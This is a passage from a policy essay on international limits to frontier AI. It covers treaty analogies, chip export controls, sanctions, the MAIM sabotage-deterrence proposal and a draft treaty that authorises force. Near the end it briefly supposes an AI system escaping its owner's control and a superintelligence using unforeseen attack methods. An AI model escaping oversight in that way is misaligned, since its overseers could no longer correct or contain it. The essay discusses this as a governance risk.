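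The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply with its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and, from 1991, a fund to pay their extra costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years and a promise of up to $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received about $5 billion. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty, and the world has phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals.

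AI shares some of the conditions that made this possible. A few companies made most CFCs, just as a few make advanced chips. But those companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while a developer that stops training frontier models has no equally profitable alternative. The United States also led the ozone negotiations, but it opposes international rules for AI. The protocol's history is especially discouraging for the import ban. In 1993, its members decided that it was not feasible to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. A ban on products designed with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

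The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets minimum standards for aviation and audits governments, while national regulators impose the penalties. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds a country's safety oversight inadequate, it downgrades the country's rating, and that country's airlines cannot add routes to the United States. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law. Trager and colleagues point out that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose several thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the ratings worked.

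The aviation ratings put pressure on governments because airlines have to land where the regulator can stop them, and then lobby their own governments to improve. A company that sells AI subscriptions abroad would have the same reason to lobby, but a developer that publishes its model for free or uses it only internally would not. Aviation regulators also have agreed standards to apply, which frontier AI still lacks.

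The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses and a "black list" of the worst. It cannot fine anyone, but banks treat customers from listed countries as risky. An International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The compliance figures mainly measure whether countries have the right laws, and the FATF found that many did not yet use them effectively.

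Banks made the FATF's lists work, because every bank needs access to the dollar and to banks in other countries. Cloud companies and chip makers could do something similar for AI by refusing customers in listed states, but most of the important ones are American, so such a list would need American support. The FATF has also been gentler with powerful countries. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but it has never put the country on the grey list. Even severe financial penalties fail against some governments, as North Korea and Iran have spent years on the black list without giving in.

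### Sharing technology with members

Many states will never build a frontier model and would lose little by promising not to. They might still refuse if membership cost money and brought no benefits. In *International law and advanced AI*, Baker (2024) suggests copying the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to make them in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Members of an AI agreement might get access to the most advanced systems for public services and economic development.

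Plans differ in the benefits they offer members. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the international agency share AI's benefits, with access to advanced chips as the main reason to join. Chips suit this purpose because few companies can supply them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's plan, members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial applications, and rich members would pay part of poorer members' costs. The team expects the United States, China and other large economies to join early and pay for most of the monitoring while it is most expensive. The monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose would also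 save poor states the cost of building a technical agency.

The objection to sharing is that it spreads the dangerous capabilities the agreement is meant to contain. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A model that helps a health ministry design vaccines could also help someone design a pathogen. Trager and colleagues add that officials who learn a developer's methods while writing standards could pass them on, and that some states are believed to have used the nuclear agency to learn technological secrets.

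The danger of sharing AI depends on what members receive. If a ministry sends requests to a model on a server abroad, the provider can watch for misuse and cut off access. Supervised computing time carries more risk, since inspectors have to work out what the member is computing. Handing over chips or a model's parameters is the most dangerous, because nobody can be sure of getting them back. Sharing is also safer under a halt than under a treaty that allows capabilities to keep rising, because members would be using older models that experts have had time to study.

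The safest gifts are also the least persuasive, because a government that depends on a foreign server has to trust the country that hosts it. The American order of June 2026 gave governments a good reason not to. Members could make the offer more credible by placing servers in several countries and requiring a joint decision before cutting off access, but each extra site would give spies another place to steal the model from.

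### Rules that other people wrote

Governments also object to having no say. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that the main frameworks, including the AI Act, are gaining influence without input from most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) accuses the EU of "regulatory imperialism" because a Guatemalan company must follow European rules or give up the European market. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) calls the result compliance without legitimacy, meaning that a company does not endorse a rule by obeying it to protect its sales.

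The complaint is more convincing for AI law in general than for limits on frontier development. Guatemala has no frontier developer, so a limit on huge training runs would not burden its companies. But its people would share the danger if the rules were too weak, and would pay higher prices or lose access if they were too strict. A small founding group also has a practical reason to listen to countries like Guatemala, since Baker warns that a lack of legitimacy could shorten the agreement's life and discourage other states from joining.

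A founding group could move quickly and still give outsiders a real role. Baker recommends opening the agreement to every state that accepts its controls and committing the founders to a global version. The United States and the Soviet Union made such a commitment in their 1990 accord on chemical weapons, three years before the worldwide convention. The committee that runs the Montreal Protocol's fund has seven members from richer countries and seven from poorer ones, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reserves some board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI body could combine these arrangements by guaranteeing seats for the countries where the developers are based and giving the rest an equal vote on how to spend its money. But powerful states would probably insist on a veto over the safety standards.

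Canada is promoting a Technology Stability Board for AI, which its AI minister, Solomon, said on 3 December was needed very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026). The idea dates from a June meeting of government heads and AI executives, where Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a forum for shared standards and Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board (Hemmadi, 2026). Another executive at the meeting described the aim as aligning standards "between the democracies", which would exclude China. China and the United States have both been members of the Financial Stability Board since 2009. That board has no treaty and cannot compel anyone, so either country could fairly easily join a similar board for AI, but could also easily ignore it.

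## What can be done about those who refuse?

Some governments will refuse every inducement to limit frontier AI. Other countries can then deny them chips, cut off the computing power they rent, impose sanctions, sabotage their projects or attack them. Of these measures, only chip controls have been used much in AI. There is no public evidence that any government has sabotaged or bombed a data centre to stop the development of a frontier model.

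### Denying chips and the machines that make them

AI chips depend on a few suppliers, which would help inspectors count the chips and also lets governments withhold them. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells, and the special memory used with AI chips comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The United States applies its export rules to many foreign products that depend on American technology, so even a Taiwanese factory may need US permission to supply a Chinese customer.

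The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could make it virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI chips. An outsider's existing chips would wear out slowly. If a state lost a tenth of its stock every year, it would still have half of it after six and a half years.

Export controls are less decisive against China, because it is building its own version of each step in the chip supply chain. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales to China of its best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine there.

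American policy has changed direction several times since the start of 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from President Biden's last days in office to limit chip exports to most of the world. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that an older requirement remained in force. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even at a site in another country. The Commerce Department's export control bureau reminded exporters of this requirement in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 (BIS, 2026).

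The largest loosening came in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials approve sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, whereas they previously presumed they would refuse. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, and its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

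The cap still allows a lot of chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could sell 500,000 in China. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these would add more than a quarter to China's stock of roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

Smugglers have also evaded the controls on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many chips as fast as H100s could repeat Grok 4's training in about 12 weeks.

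American officials are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That would buy about 380,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. The article says some of the chips may have gone to China, but nobody has publicly established how many, if any, did.

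### Do the controls slow China down?

Some of the best evidence that export controls on chips constrain AI developers comes from China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company was short of advanced chips, not money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's.

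But a large loss of computing power causes a fairly small delay. If the leaders' effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, halving a follower's compute adds only about two months to its lag (ln 2 ÷ ln 50 = 0.18 years). The follower can recover some of that time by distilling American models.

Some evidence also suggests that the controls speed up Chinese chip-making. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and much of that business went to Chinese suppliers. A Chinese state fund for the chip industry raised about $47 billion in 2024. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced working chips. The controls cannot explain all of this, since China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015. Huawei's output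 is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

The controls therefore seem to gain some months of delay now but weaken leverage in perhaps ten years. That trade-off is good for a government that expects dangerous systems soon, but doubtful for one that expects them in 2040. The case for withholding chip-making machines is stronger than for withholding chips. China would probably subsidise Huawei whether or not Nvidia could sell there, but Huawei cannot easily make more chips without foreign machines.

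### Cutting off rented computing

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Data centres and chip exporters must also check who owns or controls their customers, according to CyberScoop. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences, because officials think buyers there are more likely than most to pass the chips on.

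A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a chip is hard to recover once it has been sold. But the company has to know who its customer is, and a developer could rent through a shell company in a country that nobody suspects or spread a training run over several providers. The rule took effect immediately, and there is little evidence yet of how well it works. Its reach may also depend on Congress. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican, to extend physical export controls to remote access, which he has argued they do not cover.

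A ban on renting also has a drawback for safety. Customers who use American chips in Malaysia are easier to watch than those who use Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, and the United States can threaten to disconnect the ones in Malaysia. Washington could instead let Chinese companies rent chips for small jobs but not for large training runs, though cloud companies would then have to monitor what their customers were computing.

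### Sanctions

Wider sanctions can freeze a company's assets, shut a country's banks out of the dollar system or deny visas to its officials. They work best when most large economies take part and the target cannot retaliate. Both conditions would probably hold for a small state that sheltered a developer fleeing regulation.

China can retaliate against export controls. In September 2025 the United States extended its controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. The next month China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers worldwide need for magnets and electronics. Each government then suspended its new measures for a year. The American suspension ran from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). Concern about China's reaction may also have delayed restrictions on the company Megaspeed. ABC News reports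 that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have held them back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States decide in advance how it would respond to the theft of model weights or an attack on its AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions among the options. The paper recommends keeping the detailed plan largely secret and publishing a short, less specific warning. A government that issues such a warning must be ready to act on it, or its next one will have little credibility.

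### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter any state from seeking dominance through AI. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

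Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would spy on each other's AI projects. If one state seemed close to overwhelming superiority, the others would first sabotage its work secretly, for example by corrupting a training run. They could then escalate to overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to missile strikes, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Knowing this, no state would try to gain such superiority. The arrangement can work only if rivals can detect a dangerous project, if everyone knows roughly what would provoke an attack, and if the victim limits its retaliation.

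Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that today's projects are easy to find and attack, because a frontier data centre is too large and too hot to hide underground and most laboratories have poor security. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reply that developers could spread training over many sites or conceal it. Even if a rival can see the buildings, it may not be able to judge what the models inside can do.

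*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep criminals from stealing their models, but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and damage the projects. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking, missiles would be the only threat left. A company that followed the usual advice to protect its model weights would therefore make the arrangement less stable.

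Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human involvement. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis objects that this is far too late, since such a project might reach superintelligence before anyone could respond. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that a threat can work without an exact line. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down.

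Recent experience supports the critics on this point. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could not measure precisely how much the company's progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service would have much less information when deciding whether to attack.

Retaliation is probably the most dangerous problem. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would deter nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, which at least adds warnings, gradual steps and talks. They also expect governments to accept sabotage more readily once they understand the stakes.

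Even a state that expected sabotage might not be deterred by it. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. If a government values dominance at a hundred times what the project costs, it will go ahead unless sabotage has a better than 99% chance of stopping it. In a passage of *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that gives up its project in response to a threat loses the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

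Nuclear deterrence does not have this weakness. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is a fixed cost. With π = 0.1, D = 100 and I = 1, the prize must be worth more than 910. If retaliation would be ten times as destructive, the threshold rises to 9,010. The loser of an AI race cannot retaliate in this way. Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison because MAIM stops a project before it succeeds and never relies on retaliation, but their answer is fair only if sabotage reliably works.

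A better argument for sabotage is that it is useful even when it fails to deter. A state that expects attacks must spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and others can infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. On the present evidence, threats of sabotage could delay a determined rival but not stop one. Abecassis would move the line back to things outsiders can count, such as chip factories or large concentrations of chips. This would be easier to enforce but would also restrict a great deal of harmless AI.

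The United States is the most likely target of these measures because it leads in frontier AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the country might reassure governments that would otherwise be tempted to attack first, for example through diplomacy, rules on internal use, or AI systems designed to respect other states' sovereignty. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint and reassurance to threats of preventive war.

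There is some tension between reassurance and warning the public. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) examines what could tempt a state to start a preventive war. Clark (2025) sums up its answer in *Import AI 430* as being that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Officials who persuade foreign leaders that superintelligence is near may therefore get them to negotiate, or give them a reason to attack.

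### What the Scher draft would permit

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues explicitly authorises force. Article XII covers any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, that is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. Except in an emergency, members should first try trade restrictions, sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If there is credible evidence and nothing else has worked, a member may hack the project, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military means.

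The draft requires these "Protective Actions" to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must minimise harm to civilians where practical, and may not annex territory or try to change the target's government. It must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, as soon as security allows. Other members agree not to retaliate, and the executive council reviews each action for compliance.

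A member that leaves the treaty is still a target if it later tries to build superintelligence. To leave, it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

The most obvious objection is the risk of escalation. Members may promise not to retaliate, but the state under attack may be a non-member that has made no such promise. A strike on a data centre in a small country without nuclear allies might not lead to further conflict, but a strike on one in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues answer that force is a last resort, and that an explicit threat makes it less likely to be needed. This reply is reasonable for weak states, but it does not help much if one of the two leading members breaks the agreement.

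The plan's legal basis is also weak. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but few would extend it to a danger that might be years away. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. Scher and colleagues argue that threats from superintelligence could develop so quickly that self-defence may have to come before any attack. Members could accept that interpretation among themselves, but their treaty could not remove a non-member's rights.

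An attack could also hit a site that has followed the rules. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had. Suppose that 2 of 200 large data centres are breaking the rules, and that intelligence analysts judge each site correctly 95% of the time. They would flag about two guilty sites and ten innocent ones, so each flagged site would have only a 16% chance of being guilty. Inspections before any attack would reduce this danger, but the draft can only require members, not non-members, to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's request.

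Scher and colleagues say that written rules help prevent misuse, and that states will defend themselves whether or not a treaty allows it. But the council reviews an attack only after it happens, and the two states that lead the council are also the most able to carry out an attack.

### What the nuclear record suggests

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine states have them today, although many more could have built them. Pressure played a large part in some of their decisions not to.

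| State | What it did | What seems to have mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan | Abandoned secret programmes in the 1970s and 1980s | Dependence on American protection |
| South Africa | Dismantled six bombs around 1990 | Fewer threats abroad and political change at home |
| Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | Gave inherited Soviet warheads to Russia by 1996 | Money, recognition and promises of security |
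| Libya | Gave up its programme in 2003 | Sanctions, secret talks and the seizure of centrifuge parts at sea |
| North Korea | Left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 | Sanctions failed, and a war would have devastated Seoul |

Pressure worked best on states that depended on the United States. Gulf states that need American chips are in a similar position today, but China is not. North Korea was poor and isolated, yet the Security Council's sanctions after its first nuclear test did not stop it from building dozens of warheads. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's main reactor site but held back, partly because North Korea could shell Seoul. A state that can do terrible damage with conventional weapons can therefore resist much stronger opponents.

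Some states that disarmed were later attacked. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program, and NATO bombing helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. A government asked to give up advanced AI would want better guarantees than Libya and Ukraine received.

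Attacks on nuclear sites have had mixed results. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, but Iraq moved to a larger and more secret programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and by the end of that year inspectors could no longer verify where its most highly enriched uranium was. Force would probably work less well against AI, because bombing a data centre would destroy the chips but not any copies of the model stored elsewhere.

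The comparison is also too optimistic about deterrence. Other countries have lived with North Korea's weapons for 20 years because its leaders know that using them would be suicidal. Deterrence could restrain a government that owned a dangerous AI system, but not a system that had escaped its owner's control.

### Defences that need nobody's consent

A country can also make itself harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes this idea from the Cold War, when each superpower worried less about a surprise attack once it was confident it could survive one. The paper proposes that the United States strengthen its AI industry and the systems that support it so that they could also survive an attack, which would reduce both the reward for attacking and the pressure to race.

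In computer security, the most useful step may be to install fixes faster. Criminals can use open-weight models to build attacks cheaply from published fixes, but these attacks work only against computers that don't yet have the fixes. Automatic updates shorten the time that computers are exposed. Power companies can keep their control systems off the internet, and hospitals can practise working from backups. Developers could also give defenders early access to new models, so that defenders can find weaknesses before criminals get similarly capable models.

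Biological defences can interrupt an attack at several points. A model may describe a dangerous virus, but a terrorist still has to make it, often with synthetic DNA from a commercial supplier. Governments can require suppliers to check orders and customers. They can also test sewage for new pathogens, stockpile good masks and prepare to make vaccines quickly. An attacker can avoid one country's screening by ordering from a supplier abroad, but sewage tests and masks help wherever the DNA came from. They would also help in a natural pandemic, so even people who doubt the risks of AI have a reason to pay for them.

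Preparation can also help a country compete. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries should measure their gains from AI after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that came second in developing advanced AI could end up ahead if it coped better with the damage. RAND, which published the paper, adds that this ability matters more as the risks become more severe and spread more easily.

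Scher and colleagues support such measures but do not think they are enough. Some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than defending against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have an advantage for months or years before power grids and hospitals catch up. A superintelligence might also use methods that nobody has prepared for. Defence is therefore most useful against criminals and small states whose models are some way behind the frontier, and these are also the outsiders that treaties and export controls are least likely to reach.
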